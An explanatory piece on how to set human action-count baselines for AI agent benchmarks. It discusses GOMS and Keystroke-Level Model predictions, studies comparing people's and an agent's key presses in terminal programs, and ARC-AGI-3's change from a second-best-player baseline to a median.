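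If a script moves the mouse and presses keys, the harness can count each input as an action. If it edits the data directly, there is no human click to compare it with. The benchmark's designers then have to either forbid such scripts or add a second reference path for a person who is also allowed to use them.

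## What does a GOMS-style model predict about a human user?

A GOMS-style model usually predicts how many seconds a skilled person would take to complete a task with an interface, even one that has not been built. Someone without the careful annotators and working software needed to record a reference path can try to calculate a human baseline with such a model. However, an action-efficiency score needs a number of actions, which the analyst has to supply in the simplest GOMS model.

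### Goals, operators, methods and selection rules

GOMS began with research on text editors at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. *Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems* (Card, 1978) described how people edit in terms of goals, operators, methods and selection rules, which give GOMS its name. *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems* (Card, Moran and Newell, 1980) then proposed a simpler version for software designers. Card, Moran and Newell covered both in their 1983 book, *The Psychology of Human-Computer Interaction*.

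Suppose a bookkeeper has to enter 48250 as the March figure in a budget spreadsheet. A goal is what the user has to accomplish. Here the goal is to enter the figure, and its two subgoals are to select the right cell and to put the number in it.

An operator is an elementary act that serves a goal, such as moving the mouse pointer or pressing a key. Mental and perceptual acts, such as checking the number on the screen, are also operators.

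A method is a sequence of operators and subgoals that achieves a goal. The bookkeeper can select the cell by pointing at it and clicking, or by pressing an arrow key until the highlight reaches it. When a goal has more than one method, a selection rule determines which one the user picks. The bookkeeper's rule might be to use the arrow keys if the cell is at most three cells away, and the mouse otherwise.

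*The GOMS Family of Analysis Techniques* (John and Kieras, 1994) points out that whether something is a goal or an operator depends only on how much detail the analyst wants. An analyst could treat "enter the March figure" as a single operator lasting several seconds, or break it into individual key presses. Card tried nine levels of detail for the same editing model. Benchmark designers face the same choice when they decide what counts as one step.

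### The Keystroke-Level Model

The Keystroke-Level Model (KLM) works at the level of single key presses and mouse movements. The analyst lists the operators in a task, looks up a standard time for each and adds the times together. The sum, as it appears in the University of Auckland's *Physical and device models*, a set of lecture slides, is

T = T_K + T_P + T_B + T_H + T_D + T_M + T_R

where each term is the total time spent on one type of operator. D stands for drawing lines with the mouse, and R for waiting while the system responds. Neither matters in the spreadsheet example. The other five do, but only two of them send a click or a key press to the computer.

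| Operator | What the user does | Standard time | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | Presses a key | 0.28 s | 1 |
| P | Points at a target with the mouse | 1.1 s | 0 |
| B | Presses or releases a mouse button | 0.1 s | Two make one click |
| H | Moves a hand between mouse and keyboard | 0.4 s | 0 |
| M | Prepares mentally | 1.35 s | 0 |

These times are averages. The figure for K is for an ordinary office worker who types 40 words a minute. An expert typist needs about 0.12 seconds per key, and someone who has never used a keyboard needs about 1.2 seconds. Pointing takes between 0.8 and 1.5 seconds, depending on the target's distance and size.

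The mental operator M is the hardest to handle because nobody can observe it directly. It represents the pause of about a second in which a user remembers a file name or finds something on the screen, but not the time spent solving a hard problem. *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* (Kieras, 1993) recommends 1.2 seconds for M instead of 1.35.

*The Keystroke-Level Model*, a chapter of Card, Moran and Newell's 1983 book, gives rules of thumb for deciding how many Ms to include. The analyst first writes down the physical operators, then puts an M before every key or button press that isn't part of typed text or a number, and before every pointing movement that selects a command. John and Kieras also put an M before pointing movements that begin a sequence of direct manipulation, such as selecting something and dragging it.

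The analyst then deletes an M in any of these cases:

- The user fully anticipates the operator during the previous one. People who point at a button are already prepared to click it.
- The key press belongs to a familiar unit, such as the name of a command. Only the M before the whole unit remains.
- The key is a redundant terminator, such as a second Return straight after the first.
- The key ends a string that is always the same. If the string varies, the M stays.

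All four are based on the idea that people prepare for a familiar chunk of activity as a whole. Where the Ms go therefore depends on the user's knowledge, because a sequence that is one chunk for an experienced user may be several for a beginner.

Now suppose that the bookkeeper's hand is on the mouse. The bookkeeper finds the cell (M), points at it (P), clicks (2B), moves a hand to the keyboard (H), recalls the figure (M), types five digits and presses Enter (6K):

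M + P + 2B + H + M + 6K = 1.35 + 1.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.35 + 1.68 = 6.08 seconds

Under a strict reading of the rules, the second M goes before Enter instead of before the digits. The digits get no M because they are a number, while Enter keeps one because it ends a string that changes from month to month. The total stays the same, and Kieras advises analysts to care more about the number of Ms than about their exact positions. With his value for M, the prediction falls to 5.78 seconds. The click and six key presses are the same in all of these predictions, but an analyst who thinks the bookkeeper both recalls the figure and checks it before pressing Enter would add a third M and get 7.43 seconds with the original value.

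### Seven inputs, three steps or one group

The bookkeeper's sequence contains twelve KLM operators, but two are pauses and one is a hand movement, so twelve isn't a usable action count. Even for pure typing, the number of operators can differ from the number of inputs. *Evaluating the Viability of Additive Models to Predict Task Completion Time* (Lane, Tahmid and colleagues, 2026) explains the KLM by breaking the typing of "cat" into three finger movements and three key presses, which makes six operators for three inputs.

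Under the counting rules compared earlier, the spreadsheet sequence is seven inputs, three steps (with the typed number as one) or a single group.

The choice affects how much the benchmark penalizes wasted actions. For example, an agent might do the same work but then needlessly take a new screenshot and click the cell again.

| Counting rule | Bookkeeper | Agent | Efficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
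| Every click and key press | 7 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Typed number as one step | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Actions planned from one screenshot as one group | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

The KLM can't help us choose between these rules, because its prediction for the bookkeeper is 6.08 seconds in every row. We also can't infer the number of actions from the time. The model predicts 6.11 seconds for a user who pauses once and then presses 17 keys, which is almost the same time for more than twice as many inputs.

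John and Kieras state that the analyst must specify the method, which the KLM then uses to predict how long the task will take. The sequence of actions is therefore an input to the KLM. An action count taken from a KLM analysis, like a reference path, is one person's view of how to do the task. The standard operator times don't confirm that count, even if many experiments support them.

The same goes for the minimum counts in *From Prompts to Protocols*, which are calculations about the software more than predictions about people. In *From Topology-Optimization Brief to Solver-Checked Release*, Yang and Wang (2026) evaluate an AI agent for engineering design. They make the distinction explicit by reporting modelled user actions separately and leaving human usability to a future study with participants.

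Kieras explains how to represent a beginner in the model, but in his example this adds mental operators (Ms), not actions, so it doesn't yield a beginner's action count. The user deletes a file on a Macintosh by dragging it to the trash and then points back at the original window. An experienced user needs two Ms, while a new user needs seven, because new users look for each item and check the result of every step. The listed operators add up to 5.9 seconds for the experienced user and 11.9 for the new one (Kieras prints 12.6, apparently an arithmetic slip).

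The physical part for both is three pointing movements and two button operations. The model's beginner is slow but never drags the wrong file or opens a menu to see what is in it.

### Predicting the sequence with selection rules

A fuller GOMS model can predict the sequence of actions. CMN-GOMS, the version in the 1983 book, represents a user's knowledge as something like a small computer program. The analyst writes methods for a whole class of tasks, with selection rules for choosing between them. The analyst or a computer can then run the program on a particular task to get the sequence of operators.

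John and Kieras illustrate selection rules with a user who deletes a phrase in a word processor. The user can click at the end of the phrase and press Delete once for each character, or click at the beginning, Shift-click at the end to highlight the phrase, and press Delete once. In their example, the user highlights phrases of more than eight characters and deletes shorter ones character by character.

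This does produce an action count, but the count can fall when the task gets longer. Deleting eight characters takes nine inputs, the click and eight presses of Delete. Deleting nine characters takes only three inputs, if a Shift-click counts as one, so one extra character cuts the human baseline by two thirds. An agent that always highlights the phrase would have an efficiency ratio of 3 on the eight-character task and 1 on the nine-character task.

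The prediction here depends entirely on the selection rule, so the analyst needs a good reason for choosing that rule. If nobody has observed the users, the obvious assumption is that skilled people use the best method they know. Kieras instructs analysts to work out either the best way to do the task or the way they assume users will do it.

For a model that predicts time, "best" naturally means fastest, and the fastest method may not be the one with the fewest actions. Suppose that the bookkeeper's hands are on the keyboard and the March cell is seven cells away. Using the mouse means moving a hand to it, pointing, clicking and moving the hand back, which takes 2.1 seconds. Seven presses of an arrow key take 1.96 seconds. (Both figures leave out mental preparation, which might differ a little between the methods.)

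A bookkeeper who wants to save time therefore uses the arrow keys and needs 13 inputs in total, compared with 7 for one who clicks. An agent that clicks has an efficiency ratio of 1.86 against the first person and 1 against the second. Judged by the first ratio, the agent would seem far more efficient than a skilled human. But the person used more inputs to save the time it takes to move a hand between devices, and the agent has no hand to move.

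Skilled people also differ in their selection rules. In the editing experiments behind the original GOMS model, one secretary at a video display moved down line by line if the next correction was less than about ten lines away. Another secretary switched to searching for text at about five lines. On a slower terminal, the first secretary stopped moving line by line at about three. A correction six lines away could therefore take a different number of key presses for each secretary, and for the first secretary on the slower terminal.

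An analyst can learn such rules by watching users. But this requires the participants the model was supposed to replace, although a few might be enough for many similar tasks.

### Learning time and parallel activity

Two later GOMS variants extend what the models can predict about time. NGOMSL (Natural GOMS Language) describes methods in structured sentences and connects them to a simple theory of how people carry out procedures. CPM-GOMS represents several activities happening at once. CPM stands for both "cognitive-perceptual-motor" and "critical path method", a technique for scheduling projects.

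John and Kieras applied all four techniques to the same job, moving a phrase in a word processor. The table gives their predictions for highlighting the phrase, which takes one ordinary click and one Shift-click.

| Model | What it provides | Predicted time to highlight the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| KLM | A quick sum for a given sequence | 4.23 s |
| CMN-GOMS | A choice between methods | 4.23 s |
| NGOMSL | An estimate of learning time | 6.18 s |
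| CPM-GOMS | Overlapping activities | 2.21 s |

The longest prediction is almost three times the shortest, even though all four models describe the same visible actions. NGOMSL's prediction is longer mostly because it includes more mental operators and adds 0.1 seconds for each statement the user carries out.

CPM-GOMS predicts a shorter time because it assumes an extremely practised user, whose eyes find the target while the mouse is already moving and whose left hand presses Shift before the right hand has finished pointing. The predicted time is the length of the critical path, the longest chain of operations that must happen one after another. John and Kieras warn that the technique underestimates the time ordinary text editing takes, and that it suits work like a telephone operator's, which involves talking, listening, reading and typing at the same time. The overlap doesn't change an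 action count, because pressing Shift early is still a key press.

NGOMSL's learning time looks more relevant to newcomers. The estimate for the methods themselves is

learning time = 17 seconds × new statements + 7 seconds × new items to memorize

where the items are things like the name of the menu that contains a command. Someone who knew none of the methods for moving text would need 801 seconds, or about 13 minutes, plus the time it takes to perform the training tasks. If the person already knows similar methods from elsewhere in the program, the analyst deducts those statements.

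NGOMSL predicts how long it takes to learn a method from instruction. Its coefficients come from a study in which users received a demonstration and an explanation before practising at their own pace. John and Kieras recognize that a person working out an interface alone is in a very different position. If a method consists of pressing one unlabelled control key, the predicted learning time is tiny, but the user may have no way of discovering which key it is. They mention experienced users of one word processor who got completely stuck on another because they couldn't work out how to scroll. NGOMSL has no term for the keys that users try while looking for the right one.

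Software such as CogTool can do much of the modelling work. An analyst mocks up the screens of an interface and demonstrates a task on them, and CogTool adds the mental operators and estimates how long a skilled user would take. The demonstration fixes the sequence of actions, as the written list does in a KLM built by hand.

CogTool makes its estimates with ACT-R, a general theory of human cognition implemented as a computer program. Such theories also cover memory, learning and problem-solving, so a researcher could in principle build an ACT-R model that learns an interface by trying things. Counting that model's actions, including its mistakes and detours, would give a predicted action count for a newcomer. The prediction would depend on the added account of learning, which a standard GOMS model doesn't contain.

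### A practised user on a known task

GOMS predictions assume that the user is skilled, the task is routine, the user already knows a method for it, and nothing goes wrong. In *The GOMS Model of Manuscript Editing*, Card, Moran and Newell describe the model as complete only for error-free behaviour. All four assumptions tend to lower the predicted action count because they leave out the times a person tries something that doesn't help.

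Errors are the clearest case of the KLM undercounting a person's actions. A bookkeeper who types a wrong digit, presses Backspace and types the right one has used two extra inputs, which the KLM leaves out of its sequence. Its predicted time can still be about right for a person who makes a few mistakes, because the standard time for a key press includes time spent on quickly corrected slips. That figure comes from typing tests that divide the total time by the number of correct keystrokes.

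The four assumptions are nearly true for someone who has filled in the same budget every month for years. Seven inputs is a good guess for this person if the analyst chose the right method, though occasional slips would raise the average slightly. In the heating-panel example, a GOMS analysis would give a count close to the caretaker's and far below the typical newcomer's.

John and Kieras compare GOMS times to official fuel-economy ratings, which few drivers achieve but which still help buyers choose between cars. An action baseline that few people achieve can likewise be used to compare two agents on the same task, because the one that takes fewer actions has the higher efficiency ratio whatever the human count is. But whether either ratio is above 1 depends on the human count, so the fuel-economy argument doesn't support claims that an agent is more efficient than a person.

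The assumptions of GOMS don't hold for an unfamiliar game. A GOMS analysis starts from a list of the user's goals, which John and Kieras say must come from outside the model. A first-time ARC-AGI-3 player has no such list and no methods yet, so selection rules have nothing to choose between. An analyst who has learned the game could write down an efficient solution and calculate how long it takes to enter. The number of actions in that solution approximates the optimal count rather than the number a newcomer would take.

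The gap is so large because the KLM omits acquisition, the part of a task in which the user works out what to do, and predicts only execution, the part in which the user does it. In ordinary text editing, this omission leaves out some seconds but hardly any actions, since a typist finds out what to do by reading a marked-up page. In an unknown game, players find out what to do by pressing keys and seeing what happens, so the KLM leaves out those actions.

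GOMS-style models can apply to games. John and Kieras describe research in which a slightly relaxed version of CMN-GOMS predicted the individual key presses of a nine-year-old playing a video game. The child was an expert at that game and already had goals and methods for the researchers to model. Someone who had mastered an ARC-AGI-3 game could also be a suitable subject, but the benchmark uses first-time players as its reference.

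A GOMS model could still describe the routine parts of a newcomer's play, such as walking across a familiar room to a door. Peck and John similarly modelled a programmer's routine use of a help system while learning a new language, a task that was otherwise problem-solving. For an action baseline, the analyst would have to decide where exploration ends and routine execution begins, although the two often overlapped in the recordings Liu and colleagues studied.

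## How closely do model predictions match what people do?

A baseline from a GOMS-style model is useful only if people behave roughly as the model predicts. The main tests of these models are encouraging, but they compare predicted times with measured times. The researchers already knew the sequence of actions when they calculated the times, so the tests don't show whether a model can predict how many actions people take. The best evidence on action counts comes from a 2026 study in which people and an AI agent did the same tasks in text-based programs.

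### Tests of predicted time

When Card and colleagues introduced the KLM in 1980, they checked its predictions in a user study. Lane and colleagues put the error at around 20%.

An error of 20% has since become a common standard. John and Kieras advise designers to trust a predicted difference between two systems if it is larger than 20%. Predictions with this error are accurate enough to reject a clearly slower design. But the same error in an action count could make an agent appear slightly more efficient than a person when it is slightly less efficient.

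The most impressive test, *Project Ernestine* (Gray, John and Atwood, 1993), compared two workstations for telephone operators who connected calls and recorded who would pay for them. New England Telephone was considering the newer one, and each second saved per call was worth about $3 million a year. The new workstation displayed information faster and removed at least one keystroke from most calls. A simple calculation from these advantages predicted that operators would need almost 20% less time per call.

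Gray and colleagues filmed experienced operators handling scripted calls on the old workstation and built a CPM-GOMS model for each of 15 call types. They modelled the same calls on the new workstation from the manufacturer's specifications, without watching anyone use it. After weighting the results by how often each call type occurs, they predicted that calls would take an average of 0.63 seconds longer on the new workstation.

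Meanwhile, the company ran a four-month trial with 24 operators on each workstation, which produced usable data on 72,390 calls. Gray and colleagues left the first month out of the comparison because operators were still learning the new system. In the other three months, the new workstation was 0.65 seconds slower per call, which would have cost the company almost $2 million a year.

The predicted times were about 4% too short for both workstations, so most of the error cancelled out in the comparison. Averaging over many calls also cancelled some of the error in individual categories. In six of the 15 categories, the scripted call used in the model differed in length from real calls of that type by more than 20%. A benchmark that scores each task separately can't rely on such errors cancelling out.

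The workstation with fewer keystrokes was slower. An operator's activities overlap, so removing a keystroke shortens the call only if something else was waiting for it. John and Kieras describe a similar case from 1982, in which operators looked up telephone numbers. Their employer had taught them to type as few letters as possible and search the resulting list by eye. A KLM analysis led to the recommendation that they type many more letters, because long lists took too long to search and operators often missed the right name. As with the bookkeeper's arrow keys, the faster method needed more key presses.

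Project Ernestine didn't test predicted keystroke counts. Gray and colleagues took the keystrokes for their models of the old workstation from the videos, including some unnecessary ones that operators made even though they all had at least two years of experience. According to the company, some of these were habits left over from obsolete procedures. The researchers had no way of predicting which unnecessary keystrokes operators would make on the new workstation, so they used the manufacturer's procedures to model it. The project didn't test choice of method either, since there was often only one correct way to handle a call.

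A model's accuracy can also depend on who builds it. John, Prevas and colleagues tested an early version of CogTool in *Predictive Human Performance Modeling Made Easy* (2004). They used existing data from 20 people who had looked up one or two telephone numbers through a dialog box or a pop-up menu. The four tasks took between 4.3 and 25.5 seconds on average. The tool's predictions were off by 6% on average, and the worst was 19% too low. Earlier hand-built models of the same tasks had average errors ranging from 7% for one expert modeler to 46% for one novice.

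With the new tool, a person who had never built such a model got exactly the same predictions as an expert. Both demonstrated the prescribed clicks and typing, so the test covered only time. The test was easier than Project Ernestine because the answers were already public. The modellers typed letters in place of some digits to compensate for a simulated typist that returned its finger to the middle row after every key.

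Lane and colleagues tried the same approach in augmented reality, where a headset adds virtual objects to the user's view. In one study, 24 people selected buttons from a virtual menu with six input methods, such as pointing a controller or looking at a button and tapping two fingers together. In the other, 20 people moved and resized virtual cylinders with five of these methods. Average predicted and measured times agreed within 20% for every method except pointing a controller and blinking to confirm. The models predicted that this method would be the fastest in both studies, but it came fourth in the first and third in the second. The models correctly predicted which method was faster in 11 of 15 pairs for the menu and 7 of 10 for the cylinders.

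Again, this was a test of time. The next menu button was always highlighted in red, so participants had no choice to make about what to press. Lane and colleagues also excluded failed trials and had participants repeat them. In the cylinder study, the failure rate reached 24.9% for one method, probably because people had to tap their fingers repeatedly before the headset noticed. The researchers then removed another 1,521 trials with unusually large differences between predicted and measured time, about a fifth of the total. (The reported total of 7,680 trials would fit 24 participants, not 20, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

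These exclusions make sense for measuring how quickly people move when nothing goes wrong, but in an action count they would remove many of the attempts in which people needed extra actions.

### The same 84 tasks for people and an agent

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, counted the keys that people and an agent pressed in programs with terminal user interfaces. These programs draw their menus and panels in text, and people operate them mostly from the keyboard. The benchmark, TUINAUT-BENCH, has 84 tasks in 15 such programs, including renaming a file and adding a line to a card on a task board.

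The six participants each had more than five years of programming experience and were used to working in a terminal, but they hadn't seen the tasks before. Each attempted every task in a shuffled order, without a mouse. They later repeated the tasks they had failed, but the comparison uses their first attempts. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, received the screen as plain text. It attempted each task three times, with no memory of earlier runs and no access to the program's files or code.

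Hu and colleagues describe the agent's work with Agent-KLM, which keeps the KLM's distinction between mental preparation and physical action. They measure two quantities after the agent has done the task, rather than predicting a time. Interpretation cost is the number of tokens the agent writes while reasoning, and operation cost is the number of keys it presses.

The human counterpart of interpretation cost is the time from the first screen to submitting the task, which is a crude substitute because it includes typing time. Operation cost is easier to compare because the same counting rule applies to people and agents. Each physical key press counts once, so a capital A is two key events (Shift and A) and "Abc" is four, even if the agent sends all three letters together.

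| | Tasks completed | Average time | Average key events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 78.6% | 206 s | 49.5 |
| Participant 2 | 61.9% | 61 s | 46.3 |
| Participant 3 | 83.3% | 32 s | 34.8 |
| Participant 4 | 85.7% | 72 s | 60.0 |
| Participant 5 | 86.9% | 104 s | 58.7 |
| Participant 6 | 61.9% | 45 s | 71.8 |
| All six (costs: median for each task, then averaged) | 76.4% | 57 s | 43.5 |
| Agent (costs: median of three runs, then averaged) | 82.9% | not comparable | 34.1 |

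The agent used about 34 key events per task and the typical participant about 43, an efficiency ratio of roughly 1.3. The ratio was close to 1 against participant 3 and about 2.1 against participant 6. These two comparisons slightly favour the agent, because taking the median of three runs removes its worst ones. All six participants were experienced users of the same kind of software, so a baseline from one "expert" could have put the ratio almost anywhere in this range.

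The figure of 43 also depends on the choice of average. Taking the median for each task reduces the influence of very long attempts, so 43 is lower than the average for five of the six participants. A simple average of the six participants' figures would be 53.5.

The time participants took was a poor predictor of how many keys they pressed. Participant 1 took more than four times as long as participant 6 but pressed about 30% fewer keys.

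These counts also include failed attempts, so 43 isn't the number of key events a typical person needs to complete a task. Participants 2 and 6 completed the same share of tasks, yet participant 6 pressed over 50% more keys. The averages don't show whether participant 2 was more efficient or gave up sooner.

### An agent can rank tasks without giving the human count

Hu and colleagues ranked the tasks by how many key presses people needed and by how many the agent needed. Tasks that took people many key presses generally took the agent many too, and the rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. The study had only six participants and 15 programs, so this estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.88. For interpretation cost, the correlation was 0.62.

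Two sets of counts can differ in size even when their rank correlation is high. If an agent pressed exactly half as many keys as people on every task, the correlation would be 1, but the agent's counts would still be wrong by a factor of two.

Part of the correlation also arises because some tasks require a long piece of text, which everyone has to type. The correlation was 0.89 for printable keys and 0.48 for all other keys combined. The lower figure is a better guide to whether we can learn something from an agent about human effort that isn't obvious from the task description.

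The agent's results were a poor predictor of which tasks people could complete. The agent's overall success rate was 83% and the human rate was 76%, but the correlation between the two rates across tasks was only 0.35, with a confidence interval that included zero. On five tasks the agent had a high completion rate and people had a low one, and on six the reverse was true. A benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, which requires at least two people to finish each game, couldn't replace that check with successful runs by an agent.

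Navigation and deletion keys also made up a larger share of people's key events than of the agent's. Navigation keys, such as arrows, accounted for 42.4% of human key events and 14.2% of the agent's. Deletion keys accounted for 8.2% and 0.9%, respectively.

| Type of key | Typical participant, per task | Agent, per task | Human count divided by agent count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printable characters | 19.7 | 25.5 | 0.8 |
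| Navigation | 16.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Deletion | 2.9 | 0.25 | 12 |
| Control, such as Enter | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

The agent typed more characters than people did, so its lower total comes entirely from pressing fewer navigation and deletion keys. The deletion keys are the clearest sign of human corrections, since the agent did the same tasks with hardly any. Navigation keys are harder to interpret. Someone who presses an arrow key ten times may be lost, or may know where to go but not know the shortcut. Either way, an efficient, error-free sequence for these tasks, which GOMS normally requires, would leave out many keys that fairly skilled people press.

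Multiplying the agent's counts by 1.3 to get a human baseline is risky because, as the table shows, the right multiplier depends on the task. A task that is mostly typing might need a multiplier below 1, while one that involves a lot of moving around might need 3 or more.

The multiplier also depends on the agent. Hu and colleagues tested five combinations of model and screen format, and the average number of key events ranged from 31.9 to 42.2. The typical participant's efficiency therefore ranged from nearly equal to the agent's to about a quarter lower. The five combinations produced similar rankings of tasks by number of key events, and each ranking correlated with the human ranking.

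Repeated runs of an agent are also a poor substitute for a group of people, because they vary much less. On one 0-to-100 measure of how closely two key sequences match, pairs of people scored 29 and person-agent pairs scored 34. Pairs of agent runs scored at least 74 on every measure in the study. The agent's key sequences differed from a person's about as much as two people's differed from each other, but were nearly the same from run to run.

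Agents can still reveal differences that an ordinary GOMS analysis misses. Hu and colleagues had an agent rename something in two versions of a program, one that displayed the editing keys on the screen and one that left the agent to find them. The agent succeeded every time in both, but needed an average of 16 key events when the keys were displayed and 35 when they weren't. A GOMS model assumes that the user already knows the editing keys, so it wouldn't predict this difference. People would probably also benefit from the on-screen help, but we can't estimate by how much from six participants who used the original programs.

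### A KLM in place of participants

Yang and Wang used the KLM to estimate how much work their AI assistant would save an engineer who is setting up a design problem. For 14 tasks, the model gave these medians:

| How the engineer sets up the problem | Actions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a script for the solver | 1,530 | 480 s |
| Uses the graphical interface without the assistant | 94 | 104 s |
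| Types a written brief for the assistant | 418 | 141 s |
| Pastes an existing brief into the assistant | 8 | 25 s |

Yang and Wang label the table "A model, not a measurement" and call the standard operator times "model assumptions". The labeling is good practice because someone who saw only the drop from 94 actions to 8 could easily mistake it for a result from real users.

The drop depends heavily on the assumption that a brief already exists. If the engineer has to type it, using the assistant takes more than four times as many actions as using the graphical interface. The estimate also assumes that the engineer makes no errors, and it leaves out the time needed to check the assistant's specification against the brief. The table shows where the saving would come from, but it doesn't establish that engineers would achieve it.

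### Choosing between a model and a trial

John and Kieras report that when Xerox was designing the mouse for its Star computer in the early 1980s, the design team wanted it to have few buttons and be easy to learn but also efficient for experts. The team tested beginners directly, which was easy because everyone was new to the system. Training people to expert level would have been too slow and expensive, so the team used the KLM to estimate expert performance.

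The same division makes sense for action baselines. A model can be enough for routine work like the monthly budget, but a trial is necessary when people have to discover the rules, often make mistakes or might choose between several methods. A trial is also the only way to find out how many people fail.

A small trial can calibrate a model for a large set of fairly routine tasks. Gray and colleagues suggest that future analysts might add 4% to predicted times if other studies find the same shortfall. A similar correction could work for action counts. Suppose a benchmark has 200 office tasks, and an analyst writes an error-free action sequence for each. Office workers then do 20 of the tasks. If they typically take 1.2 to 1.3 times as many actions as the analyst's sequence on each task, multiplying the other 180 counts by 1.25 gives a reasonable baseline.

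If the multiplier varies between 1 and 4, the average is of little use for any particular task. The analyst could try separate multipliers for typing and navigation, or run trials on more of the tasks. It would also be sensible to test the correction on a few tasks that weren't used to calculate it. An agent could help choose the 20 tasks, since its ranking is an easy way to make sure the trial includes some that need few actions and some that need many.

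The correction applies only to people like those in the trial, so a baseline for newcomers requires a trial with newcomers.

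## Which people should set the baseline, and what about those who fail?

Newcomers in a trial take different numbers of actions, but a benchmark needs a single baseline. Using the second-best player instead of the typical one can cut the baseline by more than 40%. Leaving out the people who gave up can have a similar effect.

### How much people differ

Dillon and Watson (1996), in *User analysis in HCI*, cite a 1988 finding by Egan that users differ by about 20 to 1 in common tasks such as programming and text editing. Errors seem to account for much of this range, since the ratio is closer to 2 to 1 when people make no mistakes. An error-free GOMS prediction therefore leaves out most of the variation between users.

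More recent data come from METR, which times skilled professionals on software tasks to compare them with AI agents. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of successful human attempts are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. With that much variation, the slowest of about 22 people would typically take 20 times as long as the fastest, which is roughly in line with Egan's estimate. Both estimates are of time, and action counts may vary less. The six TUINAUT-BENCH participants, who had similar backgrounds, differed by a factor of two in their average number of key presses.

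Describing participants as "experts" leaves open how familiar they are with the task. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave real problems from METR's own code to experienced contractors who were new to that code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. On one problem, the maintainer needed 5 minutes and the contractor 81, and their solutions were equally good. The success rates of AI agents on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

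A description such as "members of the general public" is even less precise. Dillon and Watson complain that designers sort users into broad groups by education, age or computing experience, and that these groups have little predictive power. Two trials could both recruit from the general public and produce quite different baselines.

### From ten counts to one baseline

Suppose ten people complete a level, and the typical person in their population needs 100 actions. Assume the action counts follow a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms form a bell curve. This is a natural choice for counts that can't fall below zero but can be very high, and METR finds that it fits human completion times reasonably well.

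If the logarithms of the action counts have a standard deviation of 0.5, about two thirds of people need between 61 and 165 actions, and the slowest of ten people typically needs four to five times as many as the fastest. This assumption is moderate, since METR's figure for completion times is 0.78.

The table shows typical values for four possible baselines. The last column gives the score of an agent that takes 106 actions, the same number as the upper-median player. The score is the square of the efficiency ratio, as in ARC-AGI-3.

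| Baseline | Actions | Score of an agent that takes 106 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten | 46 | 19% |
| Second-best of ten | 61 | 33% |
| Upper median of ten | 106 | 100% |
| Mean | 113 | 114% |

The upper median is slightly above 100 because it is the sixth-lowest of ten counts, just past the middle. The mean is higher still because a few very high counts raise it. If nine people took 100 actions and a tenth took 1,000, the mean would be 190, although nobody took close to 190.

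METR avoids this by using the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the times and then converts that average back to a time. For log-normal data, this estimates the same value as the median. It uses the exact value of every time, so it is usually slightly more precise than the median in a small group, but one extreme time can still shift it.

The best and second-best counts also fall as the group grows. If all 54 people who played the ARC-AGI-3 game lp85 completed a level in our example, the second-best would typically need 39 actions, compared with 61 in a group of ten. An agent would face a much stricter standard merely because more people had tried the level. A larger group makes the median more precise but not systematically stricter.

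An expert baseline changes the population instead of the rank within it. The practised caretaker, who needed 15 actions on the heating panel when the typical newcomer needed 40, might be average among caretakers. If a benchmark is meant to test learning, choosing a better newcomer makes the baseline stricter while still comparing two learners, whereas an expert has already learned the task.

### Why ARC-AGI-3 dropped the second-best player

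ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as its baseline, to exclude the top outlier while keeping a strong human standard.

Critics objected that an AI exactly as capable as a typical participant would score far below 100%. One rough estimate at launch put the median participant at about 27%, assuming they complete 60% of the levels and take 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player. (Squaring the efficiency ratio of 1/1.5 gives 0.44, and 60% of that is 0.27.) The headline of The Decoder's article, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, added to the confusion. The article explains the second-best rule, but someone who read only the headline would expect a comparison with a typical untrained person.

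Defenders of the rule thought a test of general intelligence should have a demanding standard. People remember when a chess program beat the world champion, not when one first beat an average club player. This is a fair reason to use a strong human reference, but not to call it simply "human". Readers can easily mistake a score of 33% against the second-best of ten newcomers for a third of human ability, but in our example someone in the middle of the group gets that score.

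ARC Prize changed the baseline to reduce the effect of luck, because the median is less sensitive to luck than the second-best count. Suppose one of the slower players in our example guesses the solution immediately and becomes the fastest. The former best player is now second, so the second-best count falls from 61 to about 46. The upper median falls only from 106 to about 94.

ARC Prize switched to the median on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). On the same day, it raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that an excellent result on one level could make up for a slightly poor one on another. It reported that the two changes together raised scores for both humans and AI by half a percentage point.

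That is surprisingly small, given that our example agent goes from 33% to 100%. For AI, this is probably because scores were so close to zero. Replacing 61 with 106 as the baseline roughly triples any score below the cap. But the four leading models listed in *ARC-AGI-3* scored between 0.00% and 0.37% at release, and tripling a score of 0.25% adds only half a percentage point.

The new rule also has less effect when few people complete a level. If only two or three do, the upper median is the second-best result, so the baseline doesn't change. This was the case for the last level in five of the 25 public games. In another eight, four or five people finished the last level, so the baseline moved only from second-best to third-best. With five completers and the spread in our example, an agent that matched the third-best person would have scored about 61% under the old rule.

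These explanations don't apply to human scores. A typical participant's score should have risen by tens of points on any level that most people completed, even if the last levels hardly changed. ARC Prize doesn't say which human score rose by half a point. It may have been one already close to its maximum, such as a very strong player's.

### Who is missing from the median

Both rules use data only from people who finish. In the public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) ended with every level complete. All 10 people who played r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The completion rate is probably lower in the private games that determine official scores, because ARC Prize designed them to be significantly harder for both people and AI.

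High failure rates are common when nobody screens the participants. Dillon and Watson mention that failure rates in US Navy training often reached 50% among unselected trainees. The people who fail are unlikely to be a random sample, which is a problem for an action baseline.

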